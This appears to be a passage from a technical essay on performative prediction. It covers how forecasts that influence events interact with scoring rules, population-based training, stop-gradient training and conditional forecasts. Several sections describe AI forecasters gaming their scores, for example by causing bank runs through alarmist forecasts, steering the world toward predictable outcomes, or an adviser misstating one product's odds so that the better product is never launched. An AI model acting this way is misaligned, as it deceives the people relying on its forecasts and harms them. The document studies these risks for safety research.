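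Training on live events does not necessarily reward influence either. Suppose the website in the charity example publishes a probability p, waits to see whether the appeal succeeds, and then adjusts p by gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks. The slope of the Brier loss is 2(p − y), where y is the outcome (1 or 0). This calculation treats y as fixed, even though p helped to determine it. Since y equals f(p) on average, the adjustments push p towards f(p) and stop at the self-consistent forecast, 0.7.

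The condition for the best-scoring report has a second term for the report's effect on the event. Gradient descent on the prediction error leaves this term out, so the website's forecast stays at 0.7, although 0.8 would score better.

*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) lists four ways a forecaster could come to report 0.8. It may search over possible answers and choose the one with the best expected score. Some selection pressure other than gradient descent may act on it. It may learn from past data and then generalise badly to settings where its forecasts influence outcomes. Or its developers may train it with a method that does not use gradients.

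### Search over possible answers

An AI that forecasts bank runs might have a detailed model of how depositors behave. It could consider every whole percentage from 0 to 100, predict what depositors would do after seeing each one, and publish the one with the best expected Brier score. In the earlier example, it would publish 100% and make a run very likely.

The developers of this system may have trained its model of depositors entirely on past data, so that nothing in the training rewarded influence. The incentive to influence depositors comes from the search, which compares answers by what would happen after each one. If the model of depositors left out their reaction to the forecast, the same search would return an honest answer.

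A programmer could write such a search, perhaps hoping to make the forecasts more accurate, and a colleague who read the code could remove it. Hudson also allows that a neural network could learn to search by itself. That would be much harder to rule out, because developers cannot easily tell from a network's weights what procedure it follows.

### Selection among forecasters

Suppose a company runs many copies of a forecaster, each covering different banks, and regularly replaces the worst-scoring copies with duplicates of the best. The copies differ slightly, and some happen to be alarmist. If every bank is like the one in the example, a copy that always reports 100% has a lower expected loss than one that always gives the accurate forecast of 10%. After about 340 forecasts each, the difference in average loss is likely to be twice its standard error, so the company would soon be keeping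 the alarmist copies, even if none of them understood why alarmism improves their scores.

Krueger and colleagues tested a version of this using population-based training. This method trains several networks in parallel by gradient descent and regularly replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best-performing fifth. It also makes small random changes to settings such as the learning rate. Engineers use it to tune networks and would not normally expect it to change a network's goal.

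In the simplest test, a system repeatedly predicts two random numbers, both with an average of zero. It is scored by squared error, so the best prediction for each is zero. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one of the numbers, the other number will be exactly zero at the next step. A false prediction just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the current step's average loss, but lets the system predict the other number perfectly at the next step. If both numbers have a variance of 1, a system that always predicts zero loses 2 per step on average, and one that makes the false prediction at every step loses about 1.25.

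Systems trained only by gradient descent almost never exploited this. With population-based training and the same loss function, systems often did, especially when the population was large and the intervals were short.

Another test used a prisoner's dilemma that a system plays against its past self. Cooperating lowers the system's reward by 0.5 in the current round and raises it by 1 in the next. Krueger and colleagues set the system to maximize only its reward in the current round, so it should always defect. Ordinary training produced a system that did so, but population-based training often produced cooperation. A system that always cooperates earns 0 per round, while one that always defects earns −0.5. The selection step therefore tends to copy the cooperator, even though defecting earns more in any single round.

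Krueger and colleagues observed cooperation even when selection took place after every round instead of after several rounds. They suggest this is because a system that cooperates now probably also cooperated in the previous round, and so tends to be in a better position. A simple learning algorithm without any selection step sometimes failed for a similar reason, mostly cooperating in 10 of 30 runs, though only when the experimenters gave it a contrived starting point.

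As a remedy, they rotated the systems through different copies of the environment, so that another system would receive the benefit of each investment. In both tests, this reduced the unwanted behaviour almost to the level of ordinary training, except in some small populations with very short intervals, where up to 20% of the behaviour was still cooperative.

The last experiment simulated a news site that predicts which type of article each visitor will click. Visitors become more interested in the topics the site shows them, and those who dislike its choices visit less often. The site can therefore become more accurate by learning what its visitors like, or by ending up with visitors who are easier to predict. Population-based training improved accuracy faster, but it also changed the visitors faster and changed their interests more overall. In most runs, only one of the ten types of visitor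 remained after a few hundred steps. When Krueger and colleagues compared systems at the same level of accuracy, population-based training caused more change only when accuracy was above 60%, and less change below that. Rotating the systems did not help here.

Krueger and colleagues built the opportunity for influence into all of these environments, so we cannot infer from their results how often real systems have it. The systems were also tiny, and in the two simple tests they gained by making later predictions easier rather than by changing the event they were currently predicting. But the comparison between training methods is clean, and a developer who checked only the loss function would have missed the cause of the change.

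### From past data to live questions

The third route requires neither search nor selection. In the earlier election example, a candidate would win with probability 0.9 if nobody published a forecast. Suppose three systems have learned from past elections in which nobody read their forecasts, and all three have perfect records. When a newspaper starts publishing their forecasts, the first system still predicts what would happen without a forecast, and reports 0.90. The second predicts what will happen given its own forecast, and reports the self-consistent 0.78. The third chooses the report with the best expected score, which is 0.70.

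Training cannot have favoured any one of the three procedures, because they give identical answers whenever a forecast has no influence. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) make this point in *Conditioning Predictive Models* about large language models, which they treat as systems that predict what text the world will produce. A model's predictions never influenced its training data, so training neither rewarded nor penalised taking such influence into account. A penalty would have required an example in which the prediction should have changed the world but didn't.

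The training text may also teach the model how to reason about influence. It contains predictions by earlier AI systems and many passages in which people consider how others will react to their forecasts. Hubinger and colleagues think a model might continue this pattern when asked about a future that contains AI forecasters, including itself. It might cut the circular reasoning short by guessing what those systems will say. They consider it more dangerous if the model looks for a self-consistent forecast or one that makes the outcome easier to predict.

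Hubinger and colleagues' main example is a model that predicts a share price a year ahead for people who trade on its forecasts. If it predicts a fall, they sell, and the price falls. Even if all the shareholders would prefer the price to rise, each is better off selling once the forecast is out, so together they may bring about a fall that none of them wants. Where people can reject a bad outcome, a score-maximising model would have an incentive to find predictable futures that merely look good to its readers. Hubinger and colleagues also point out that predictable worlds are not generally good, since living people are harder to predict than dead ones.

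They claim only that it is plausible, and would be dangerous, for models to generally try to maximise their accuracy. This caution is justified, because the argument shows only that past data leave the model's behaviour open, and it gives no probability for any of the three forecasters in the election example. Rubi and Johannes, in *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, are somewhat more definite. They think a system is unlikely to ignore, by default, every connection between its answers and the world, but find it plausible that many training procedures produce systems that consider each forecast in isolation, without trying to make later questions easier. That would prevent the kind of investment seen in Krueger's simple tests, but such a system can still improve its score by predicting a bank run that the prediction helps cause.

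A user could avoid the problem by asking only about the past. Hubinger and colleagues discuss this option and note that the model would have to rule out that it was running during the period in question, or it might still treat its answer as able to affect the outcome. The option also excludes most of what people want from a forecaster, such as the estimate of next year's inflation that a central bank needs.

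### Training by trial and error

For the fourth route, suppose the charity website doesn't use gradients. Each month it makes a small random change to its usual forecast and keeps the change if its average loss falls. The program doesn't model donors or search over their reactions, but it measures the loss after donors have reacted, so its measurements include the term that gradient descent left out. With enough appeals, the forecast will settle near 0.8.

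Reinforcement learning can have the same effect. The system tries various answers and becomes more likely to repeat those that received a high reward. If the reward is the Brier score on live appeals, reports near 0.8 will score slightly better on average than reports near 0.7, and the system will move towards them. Most reinforcement learning uses gradients, so it falls outside Hudson's fourth route as literally stated, but those gradients are based on the reward actually received, which already includes the forecast's influence.

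The choice of questions therefore matters as much as the choice of algorithm:

| Training method | Past appeals, which the forecast could not affect | Live appeals, which it could |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent on the prediction error | True probability | Self-consistent forecast, 0.7 |
| Reinforcement learning with the Brier score as reward | True probability | Score-maximising forecast, 0.8 |

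A developer could move from the left column to the right by letting a system learn from its own published forecasts, even if the reward code stayed the same.

### Influence without self-awareness

Several of these points came up in a debate on the AI Alignment Forum in 2019. The researcher Abram Demski had published "The Parable of Predict-O-Matic", a short story about a powerful prediction machine that might make self-fulfilling prophecies. John_Maxwell (2019) replied in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)* that such a machine would not do this by default, because learning algorithms treat data about themselves like any other data. The machine's model of the world might include a device called the Predict-O-Matic, but the machine would have no special awareness that it was that device.

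John_Maxwell compared a prediction machine that accounts for its own influence to a stock analyst who is about to write that a company's shares will still be overvalued in a month. Before publishing, she realises that her column would make investors sell, so she looks for a column that will still be true after people have read it. He argued that a prediction machine would not perform this extra check unless someone had built it in. The machine also couldn't use its own answer as evidence, because it doesn't have the answer until it has finished predicting.

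Hubinger disagreed in the comments, arguing that training favours simple models. A machine that had to predict its own behaviour would be simpler, he said, if it used the same part to make predictions and to represent that behaviour in its model of the world, instead of storing the same information twice. The machine would then in effect identify itself with the device it was modelling. John_Maxwell replied that a machine may find its own predictions easy to predict without being aware of itself as an entity, and they did not settle the matter.

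Lukas Finnveden, another commenter, traced much of the disagreement to different assumptions about training. John_Maxwell assumed a fixed set of past data, and Finnveden agreed that a machine trained this way and then left unchanged would probably be harmless. But if the machine made live predictions and its developers trained it on the results, he expected training to favour versions that found self-fulfilling answers. The developers might believe they were still doing ordinary supervised learning when they had moved closer to reinforcement learning. Based on the table above, both seem partly right. Live data alone lead gradient descent to a self-consistent forecast without favouring the best-scoring one, whereas reinforcement learning on live data rewards choosing the best-scoring one.

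Other commenters showed that a machine can produce self-fulfilling forecasts without having a model of itself. Vanessa Kosoy described a machine that repeatedly predicts either A or B. A happens 99% of the time when the machine predicts A, and B always happens when it predicts B. The machine treats the outcomes as unaffected by its predictions, estimates how often each one occurs, and predicts A or B at random in those proportions. If it predicts B half the time, B happens in 50.5% of rounds, so it raises its estimate for B and predicts B more often, until eventually it always predicts B.

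This machine's forecasts drift towards the outcome that they can bring about most reliably, but the machine doesn't maximise its score, even though the drift makes it look as if it does. Suppose a prediction of A comes true 99% of the time and a prediction of B only 97%. The machine will settle on predicting B in a quarter of rounds, because at that rate its estimate of how often B occurs matches the observed frequency. It will be right 98.5% of the time, whereas it would be right 99% of the time if it always predicted A.

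The commenter Bunthut gave a stranger example. Suppose the machine has learned that "the metal box on your desk" makes whichever self-fulfilling prophecy leads to the most paperclips, but has not learned that it is the box. You ask it how likely your digital records are to survive for a century. That depends on how well you protect them, which depends on the box's answer, so the machine predicts that answer. The less safe your digital records are, the more paper you will use and the more paperclips you will need, so the box would give the lowest probability that would prove correct once you had heard it. The machine reports that probability because it is correct.

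The example is contrived, but it is a counterexample to the claim that a machine would be safe if it did not know about itself. The danger only requires the machine to believe that some forecaster makes predictions that people act on and that come true. That belief becomes more reasonable as AI forecasters become more accurate and better known.

### AI forecasters in 2025 and 2026

Many current AI forecasters are general-purpose language models with added software, which Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes as a program that leads the model through a long research process. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, the best systems combine models from several companies, and the models investigate different parts of a question and debate the answer. Their developers also re-run these systems on past events,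 using only information from before the event, to see how a change in the instructions would have affected the forecasts.

This is selection without gradient descent, as in Hudson's second route, but it cannot reward influence because the outcomes are fixed. Training the language model itself by reinforcement learning on already resolved questions, with a reward based on the Brier score, cannot reward influence either, for the same reason.

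These systems have improved quickly. When the forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) launched its FutureEval benchmark in February, its professional forecasters were still ahead of AI, and it projected that AI would overtake them by mid-2027. Metaculus reported that the professionals stayed ahead in its spring tournament, which had 173 bots and 297 scored questions. *AI forecasting in 2026* found that the professionals had beaten the team of bots in every comparison up to then. But on 5 September 2026 an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth.

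Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) reports that in July the Forecasting Research Institute found AI systems statistically indistinguishable from skilled human forecasters on its own benchmark. Its author, who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, cautions that recent tournaments are more like exhibition matches than strict head-to-head tests. Even so, people now have good reason to act on AI forecasts, which gives them more influence.

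Some AI forecasters probably already influence outcomes. Toby Shevlane, a co-founder of the forecasting company Mantic, says in Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* that customers use its forecasts when making trading decisions, and that the effect on markets is probably small but real. The company has also worked for the British government.

No forecasting company appears to have said publicly that it trains a system on questions whose outcomes the system's own published forecasts could have affected. But companies do compete on live questions. Metaculus offers $175,000 a year in prizes for bots, and some developers bet on prediction markets. This competition could in principle favour forecasters that influence events, but one bot's forecast of whether an American state will restrict data centres can hardly change the answer, so any pressure towards influence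 must be very weak at present. It would be stronger for a forecaster whose answers moved a market or guided a central bank.

To influence outcomes deliberately and get the best score, a forecaster must also predict what would happen if it published each possible answer, which AI systems may not yet be able to do well. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Experts expected gradual improvement. This limitation is weak protection, partly because selection and reinforcement learning can produce a bias that improves the score without any such reasoning.

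There also appears to be no published test of whether a current language-model forecaster distorts its answers to make events more predictable. Hudson's experiments, described in a later section, used a toy environment. A simple test would be to give a forecaster the bank-run example, including how depositors respond, and ask what probability the newspaper should print. Answers of 10%, 60% and 90% would all be accurate, while 100% would suggest that the system was maximising its score. The experimenters would have to leave the scoring rule out of the question, because a system told to get the best Brier score might answer 100% just to follow that instruction, and they couldn't then tell from its answer what its training had taught it to pursue.

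## Training a forecaster to disregard its own influence

In the previous section, gradient descent kept the charity website's forecast at 0.7 because the calculation treated the outcome of each appeal as fixed. A developer could deliberately train a forecaster this way. The forecaster then learns to match its forecasts to what happens, but the training doesn't reward it for changing what happens. Oesterheld and colleagues offer this as an alternative to redesigning the scoring rule. They build on an AI Alignment Forum post by two of them, Treutlein and Hudson.

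### Two slopes

As shown earlier, the slope of the expected score S(p, f(p)) is

g′(p)(f(p) − p) + f′(p)g(p),

where g(p) is the forecaster's stake in the event. The first term is the slope through the forecast alone, with the event's probability held fixed. The second is the slope through the forecast's effect on the world. The table gives both for the charity appeal under the Brier rule, with the score as a reward.

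| Report | Slope through the forecast alone | Slope through its effect on the appeal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.75 | −0.075 | 0.125 | 0.05 |
| 0.80 | −0.15 | 0.15 | 0 |

Training that follows the total slope raises the forecast until it reaches 0.8, where the two parts cancel. If it follows only the first part, it leaves a forecast of 0.7 unchanged and lowers any higher forecast.

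Programmers remove the second part with a stop-gradient. Machine-learning software calculates slopes by tracing how each number depends on others, and a stop-gradient passes a number on unchanged but makes the software treat it as a constant. The developer would apply it to f(p). She gets the same result if she calculates the slope of the score for each outcome that occurs and then averages those slopes, but taking the slope of the average score would bring the forecast's influence back in.

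The stake g(p) appears only in the part that the stop-gradient removes. A bonus for a bank run adds a constant to the stake but doesn't change g′(p), so it doesn't affect this kind of training. Rewording the question doesn't affect it either. The ordinary Brier rule is enough, even with three or more outcomes. Theorem 7, which ruled out a fully satisfactory scoring rule in that case, applies only to forecasters that maximise their score.

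### The oracle game

In 2020, Perdomo, Zrnic, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt described the target of such training for machine-learning models in general. They call a model performatively stable if no other model would do better on the data that results from deploying it. A forecast p* is stable in this sense if no other report has a higher expected score when the event's probability stays at f(p*).

Under a strictly proper rule, a forecast p* is stable exactly when it is self-consistent. If f(p*) = p*, the true probability is p*, and no report has a better expected score than the true probability. Conversely, if p* is stable, it must be a best report when the probability is held fixed at f(p*). The only best report is then f(p*), so p* = f(p*).

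A principal can check whether a forecast is stable from ordinary records, by seeing whether any other forecast would have fitted the recorded outcomes better. To check whether it is score-maximising, she would need to know what would have happened after forecasts that nobody published. Stability is a weak test, though. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare a stable point to an echo chamber, because the data it generates never count against it.

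Oesterheld and colleagues also describe stable forecasts as the equilibria of a game in which two players choose at the same time. The forecaster chooses a report p to maximise S(p, q). The other player chooses q and does best when q = f(p). In a Nash equilibrium, neither player could gain by changing only their own choice. This requires p = q and q = f(p), so the equilibria are the self-consistent forecasts.

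Treutlein and Hudson suggest that two parts of a single AI system could play this game, one choosing the answer and the other updating the system's beliefs about the world in light of it. Suppose the first part considers reporting 0.8 for the charity appeal. The second part concludes that the probability would be 0.725, so the first moves to 0.725, and the second then moves to about 0.706. They can stop only at 0.7. (Greaves's deliberational causal theory leads to the same equilibria if the forecaster regards its report as correlated with the event but not as a cause of it.)

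The result depends on the players choosing at the same time. If the forecaster commits to a report first, it knows the other player will respond with f(p), so it chooses p to maximise S(p, f(p)), which brings back the original incentive to influence the event. It would report 0.8 for the appeal and 100% for the bank run. An AI system is in this position if it works out how people would react to each possible answer before choosing one.

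### Retraining on the bank run

The bank-run example has three equilibria, at 10%, 60% and 90%. Suppose the newspaper publishes the same forecast for many similar banks, waits to see what proportion suffer runs, and retrains its system to report that proportion next time. Each round of retraining then replaces the forecast p with f(p).

| First forecast | After 5 rounds | After 10 rounds | After 20 rounds |
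|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 11% | 10% | 10% |
| 59% | 57% | 52% | 13% |
| 61% | 63% | 67% | 86% |
| 100% | 91% | 90% | 90% |

Any first forecast below 60% leads to 10%, and any above 60% leads to 90%. Even a system that starts at the score-maximising forecast of 100% soon becomes accurate.

The slopes of f explain this pattern. Near a self-consistent forecast, each round of retraining multiplies the distance from it by the slope there, which is 0.4 at 10%, 1.225 at 60% and 0.64 at 90%. A forecast one percentage point away from 10% is 0.4 points away after the next round, but a forecast one point away from 60% moves to about 1.2 points away. So retraining settles at 60% only if it starts there and nothing disturbs it.

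If the newspaper observed 100 banks in each round, the proportion of runs would have a standard error of about five percentage points. From a forecast of 59%, the response function moves the next forecast by only 0.2 points, so chance would determine whether the forecasts ended up calming or frightening depositors.

### When training converges

Replacing p with f(p) each round is called repeated best response, because f(p) is the best report if the probability stays the same as in the last round. It converges from any starting point if the strength of influence is below 1. If the influence is stronger, it still converges to a self-consistent forecast when it starts close enough to that forecast and the slope of f there is between −1 and 1.

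Small gradient steps work in more cases. Treutlein and Hudson prove that, for two outcomes, they converge when they start near the self-consistent forecast and the slope of f there is below 1, however steeply negative it is. The proof assumes smooth functions and a positive g′ at that forecast. In the Covid-19 example with an uncertain threshold, f falls from 1 to 0 as the report rises from 0.49 to 0.51, so its slope at the self-consistent forecast of 0.5 is −50. Starting from 0.9, repeated best response alternates between 0 and 1 forever. If each update instead moves the forecast only 1% of the way towards the resulting probability, the forecast falls to about 0.51 in just under 60 rounds, and its distance from 0.5 then roughly halves each round.

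Using older data can also help. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (2024) proves that retraining on the last two rounds is guaranteed to converge under somewhat stronger influence than retraining on the latest round alone. Suppose each extra point in a traffic forecast lowers the probability of congestion by 1.5 points. A forecast based on only the latest round overshoots by more each time, but the swings die out if each new forecast is the average of the last two resulting probabilities.

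With more than two outcomes, the proof by Oesterheld and colleagues works only if the local strength of influence is below the ratio of the smallest to the largest curvature of G at the self-consistent forecast. This ratio is 1 for the Brier rule, whose G curves equally in all directions. In the earlier three-candidate election, the ratio for the logarithmic rule is about 0.56 and the strength of influence is about 0.17, so the condition is met.

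The 2020 paper on performative stability gives a similar condition for machine-learning models and shows that the loss function must be curved. With a linear loss, retraining can alternate between two extremes forever, however weak the influence.

These results assume that the developer can observe probabilities, but in practice the developer usually has to train on single outcomes. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a proof that updating after each outcome still converges under the same kind of condition, if the steps shrink over time. The developer can publish each update immediately, which works well when influence is weak, or collect more outcomes before publishing again, which converges faster when influence is strong.

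### Measuring regret

Oesterheld and colleagues use a different approach, the theory of regret, to reach self-consistent forecasts. Regret is the difference between the score a forecaster received and the score it could have received, added up over many rounds. Different definitions of the score it could have received reward different forecasts.

They compare the forecaster with an imaginary expert who sees its forecast pₜ in each round and knows the resulting probability f(pₜ), but not the outcome. The expert's own forecast has no influence, so its best forecast is f(pₜ). Under the Brier rule, the forecaster's expected regret in that round is therefore (pₜ − f(pₜ))², the square of the distance between its forecast and the true probability. They prove that, if f is continuous and the scores don't vary too wildly, average regret tends to zero exactly when the average distance between forecasts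 and true probabilities does. The forecasts don't have to converge, so a system could keep moving between 10% and 90% in the bank-run example and still have no regret in the long run.

Other researchers compare the forecaster with whichever forecast would have scored best after its own effects, which reverses the ranking in the charity example. A website that always reports 0.7 has zero regret per appeal by the first standard and 0.005 by the second, while one that always reports 0.8 has about 0.0056 by the first and zero by the second. A developer told that an algorithm has "no regret" therefore needs to know which standard was used.

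Measuring the forecaster's regret against the best forecaster in hindsight would not work either. Someone who happened to predict every outcome with certainty would have a perfect score each time. The forecaster could then reduce its regret only by raising its own score, which would bring back the incentive to influence events.

### Markets with many small traders

A forecaster may disregard its influence simply because it has very little. In a simplified prediction market, each trader submits a probability and receives a proper score. The market publishes the average, weighted by each trader's share of the capital, and only this average affects the event. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, in equilibrium, the report pᵢ of a trader with share wᵢ satisfies

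|f(p̂) − pᵢ| ≤ wᵢ · |f′(p̂)| · |g(pᵢ)| / g′(pᵢ),

where p̂ is the market forecast. This is the earlier limit on a single forecaster's inaccuracy, multiplied by the trader's share. If every share is small enough, the market forecast is close to a self-consistent one. The next table applies this to the charity appeal, with traders of equal size who all use the Brier rule.

| Number of traders | Market forecast | True probability after it |
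|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.800 | 0.725 |
| 2 | 0.740 | 0.710 |
| 10 | 0.707 | 0.702 |
| 100 | 0.701 | 0.700 |

A single large trader can make the market forecast inaccurate, even when all the other traders are tiny. If one trader has half the capital and thousands of tiny ones share the rest, the large trader reports about 73.4% and the others 70.5%. The market forecast is then 72.0%, although the true probability is 70.5%, as the small traders report. If everyone read the small traders' forecasts instead, those forecasts would begin to influence the appeal.

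The model has only one round of trading, and every trader knows the response function. Oesterheld and colleagues don't show that an equilibrium always exists, and a market of small traders has no particular tendency to reach a good equilibrium. In the bank-run example, if everyone expects the others to report 90%, each small trader does best by reporting 90% too.

### What the training secures

When stop-gradient training converges, it removes two of the problems with score-maximising forecasters. The forecasts become accurate, and the forecaster no longer chooses among accurate forecasts to make events predictable. Treutlein and Hudson think both changes make the system safer, because people would have better information to act on, and the choice of forecast would depend on where training happened to start rather than on a goal that nobody intended.

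An arbitrary choice between self-fulfilling forecasts can have terrible results. Suppose the newspaper's first system learned from records of a panic in which 70% of similar banks suffered runs. It would start by forecasting a 70% chance of a run, and retraining on its own forecasts would raise that to 90%. If it had learned from calmer years instead, it might have started at 20% and ended at 10%. Both systems would be honest, but once they had settled, the first would lead to about nine times as many runs as the second.

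A principal who knows which outcome is better could try to choose the starting point. This requires less knowledge than designing a scoring rule with the right bonus and a small enough error, since any starting point safely below 60% would do. But she may not know that the dividing line is at 60%, and on most questions she may not know that there is one. Treutlein and Hudson suggest that such a system could be safer if the only self-consistent forecast is safe, or if one chosen at random is likely to be safe.

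Training on live events also has a drawback, because people act on the forecasts before they become accurate. A system that can predict people's reactions could avoid this by adjusting its forecast internally and publishing only the final version. However, Treutlein and Hudson warn that a system may end up optimising outcomes to find a self-consistent forecast, so they consider it safest to ask only about things that the forecast cannot influence. The risk seems greater for written forecasts than for single probabilities. The stock analyst in the earlier debate, who looked for a column that would still be true after people had read it, had to choose her words partly for their effect on investors.

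### After deployment

A stop-gradient controls how training changes a system, but not how the trained system arrives at its answers. Oesterheld and colleagues acknowledge that a system may pursue a different objective on new questions even if training gave it the right incentives.

Live training does at least provide evidence that past data cannot. In the election example, three systems with perfect records on past elections reported 0.90, 0.78 and 0.70 once a newspaper began publishing their forecasts. Stop-gradient training on such elections would leave the self-consistent 0.78 unchanged. It would lower the forecast of 0.90, which is too high once people have read it, and raise the score-maximising forecast of 0.70, which is too low. The training would therefore keep correcting a system that maximises its score wherever its forecasts have a clear effect.

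The correction is much weaker if the forecasts have little effect during training. Suppose a system maximises its expected score, but its developers train it only on appeals where the strength of influence is 0.05. It reports about 0.711 when the true probability is about 0.701. The developers would need about 7,500 such forecasts before the difference was likely to be twice its standard error. If the website later became popular and the strength of influence rose to 0.5, the same system would report 1, but the true probability would be 0.85. Good results on questions with weak influence are therefore poor evidence of how the system will perform when its influence is strong.

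Developers can also undo the stop-gradient without noticing, for example by keeping whichever learning algorithm scores best on live questions or by using ordinary reinforcement learning on those questions. Oesterheld and colleagues mention a possible remedy for reinforcement learning based on decoupled approval, a technique that draws the action a system takes separately from the action that receives feedback. A forecaster could draw two reports independently, publish one, and have the other scored against the outcome. The scored report then has no influence on the event.

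If the developers stop training the system when they deploy it, nothing corrects an error that appears only when the system's influence grows. If they continue training, each correction comes after people have acted on the forecast, which may be too late to save a bank.

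## An adviser who forecasts the results of each possible action

A forecast can influence an event only if something reacts to the forecast. In the earlier Covid-19 example, the policymakers' reaction made every forecast wrong, even though the forecaster knew that social distancing would prevent a large wave and doing nothing would allow it. The forecaster couldn't express this in a single number, because the right number depended on what the policymakers did after hearing it.

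The policymakers could instead ask for the probability of a wave if they impose distancing and the probability if they don't. The correct answers are 0 and 1. If they then choose the policy with the lower probability, they impose distancing and no wave comes, as forecast. Boeken and colleagues use this version to show that a forecasting problem with no solution can become solvable once the forecaster gives a separate forecast for each policy.

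Such a set of forecasts, one for each action the principal might take, is called a conditional forecast. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change makes one when it projects global temperatures under several scenarios for future pollution. Its projections may change which scenario governments bring about, but not how warm the planet gets under a given scenario. (Covid-19 forecasters in Germany and Poland found a simpler solution. They forecast only a short time ahead, before new restrictions could have much effect.)

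### When conditioning removes the influence

Theorem 1 of Boeken and colleagues gives a condition that guarantees exactly one correct conditional forecast. In a diagram with an arrow from each thing to whatever it directly affects, every path from the forecast to the event must pass through the principal's action. The probability of the event given each action then does not depend on the forecast. If some path bypasses the action, a correct conditional forecast may not exist, because the forecast might make itself wrong along that path, as it did in the original epidemic.

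Such a path exists if newspapers print the policymakers' forecast. Suppose a forecast above 1/2 for doing nothing frightens people into staying at home, which prevents the wave even without official distancing. The forecast for doing nothing is then self-defeating again, and no number is correct. The policymakers could keep the forecast private, or they could include the public's reaction in the question and ask how likely a wave is if they do nothing but most people stay at home anyway. Boeken and colleagues allow for several conditions, though they note that drawing them as a single box in the diagram can hide that together they block every path.

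A loose description of the action causes a similar problem. Suppose "social distancing" could mean mild restrictions, which leave a 40% chance of a wave, or strict ones, which leave a 10% chance. The policymakers choose strict restrictions if the forecast for distancing is above 25%, and mild ones otherwise. A forecast above 25% makes the true probability 10%, and any other forecast makes it 40%, so no forecast for "distancing" is correct. The forecaster can avoid this by giving separate forecasts for mild and strict restrictions.

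Hudson gives the example of a professor who chooses between nearby restaurants without specifying what to order at each. If the forecaster predicts a disappointing lunch at one, the professor may order something cheap there, which may well make the lunch disappointing. Hudson argues that dividing the actions more finely reduces this influence. But the list of actions grows quickly. A plan with ten yes-or-no details has 1,024 versions, and the forecaster may have no record of anyone trying most of them.

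The theorem also assumes that nothing hidden affects both the action and the event. Suppose the government knows whether a new strain of the virus is unusually infectious, but the forecaster gives this a 50% chance. With distancing, the chance of a wave is 40% for the infectious strain and 10% for the ordinary one. If the forecast for doing nothing is alarming, the government imposes distancing whatever the strain, so a wave follows distancing 25% of the time. If the forecast is reassuring, the government imposes distancing only when the strain is infectious, so a wave follows distancing 40% of the time. The forecast changes the probability of a wave given distancing, even though distancing works equally well in both cases. A reader could also mistake the 40% for evidence that distancing works badly.

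This approach even applies to the bank-run example if the principal conditions on the right action, which is printing a particular number. The editor could privately ask how likely a run would be after each number the newspaper might print. Honest answers would give the values of the response function, which would show the editor all three accurate forecasts. The editor could then print 10%, the least harmful of the three, whereas with a single forecast the forecaster chose among them.

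### Forecasts that help people decide

In the radiotherapy example, conditional forecasts of survival with and without treatment would have shown the medical centre that radiotherapy helped only the patients with fast-growing tumours, whom it turned away.

Zezulka and Genin, in *Prediction, Performativity, and Potential Outcomes*, argue for forecasting the results of each possible action wherever doctors or officials use predictions to decide who receives something valuable. They discuss a model, based on a study from Pittsburgh, that gave pneumonia patients a lower risk of death if they had a history of asthma. Doctors had sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, which kept their death rate down. If doctors used the model to admit only high-risk patients, they would send those with asthma home, and more of them would die. Separate forecasts of each patient's risk if admitted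 and if treated at home would have shown doctors this danger.

Zezulka and Genin also discuss a dispute over job training. Some policymakers want to reserve the best courses for people at moderate risk of long-term unemployment, because they think training would be wasted on people at high risk. Others want to help those at the highest risk first. A forecast of each person's risk can't settle this, because it doesn't show how much difference a course would make. In earlier work using Swiss administrative data, Zezulka and Genin had found that training tended to help high-risk people more. Giving them priority narrowed the gender gap in re-employment without increasing long-term unemployment overall, so both sides had reason to support it.

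Zezulka and Genin argue that self-consistency is the wrong goal in these cases because the forecasts are meant to support a decision. If an employment office predicts that someone will stay unemployed and therefore denies them a course, the prediction may well come true, but it has not helped the office decide. This objection is convincing where an official largely controls the outcome. It is weaker for inflation, because no one person chooses how millions of people will react.

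A conditional forecast needs evidence about the results of decisions that people rarely make. If a hospital has always admitted patients with asthma, its records can't show how these patients would do at home. For the same reason, a forecaster can lie about what such a decision would lead to without anyone finding out.

### Talking down the better action

The computer scientists Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm described this problem in their 2010 paper "Decision Rules and Decision Markets". In a concrete version of their example, a company can launch only one of two products. Product 1 would succeed with probability 0.5 and product 2 with probability 0.25. The company asks an adviser to forecast both probabilities, launches the product with the higher forecast, and scores the adviser on that forecast.

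| Forecast for product 1 | Forecast for product 2 | Product launched | Expected Brier loss | Expected logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 | −0.69 |
| 0.20 | 0.25 | 2 | 0.1875 | −0.56 |
| 0.50 | 0.60 | 2 | 0.31 | −0.81 |

The honest adviser in the first row has an expected Brier loss of 0.25. If the adviser lowers the forecast for product 1 to 0.2, the company launches product 2 instead. Product 2's outcome is easier to predict, so the expected loss falls to 0.1875, and the logarithmic score improves too. The company's chance of success falls from 50% to 25%, but it never launches product 1, so it never finds out that the forecast was false. The adviser's forecasts will look well calibrated in the company's records, because 25% of launches like this one will succeed, as the adviser said.

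In the third row, the adviser gets product 2 launched by exaggerating its chances instead. Both scores are worse than if the adviser had been honest, because the company then observes how product 2 performs. The adviser therefore does best to tell the truth about the product it wants launched and lie about the other.

The adviser's interests don't always conflict with the company's. Under the Brier rule, the adviser prefers the product whose probability of success is further from 0.5. That product is the worse one exactly when the two probabilities add up to less than 1. If both were drawn at random between 0 and 1, this would happen half the time. The company can end up with a much worse product. For example, the adviser would rather see it launch a product with a 10% chance of success than one with an 80% chance, because the adviser's expected loss is 0.09 for the first and 0.16 for the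 second.

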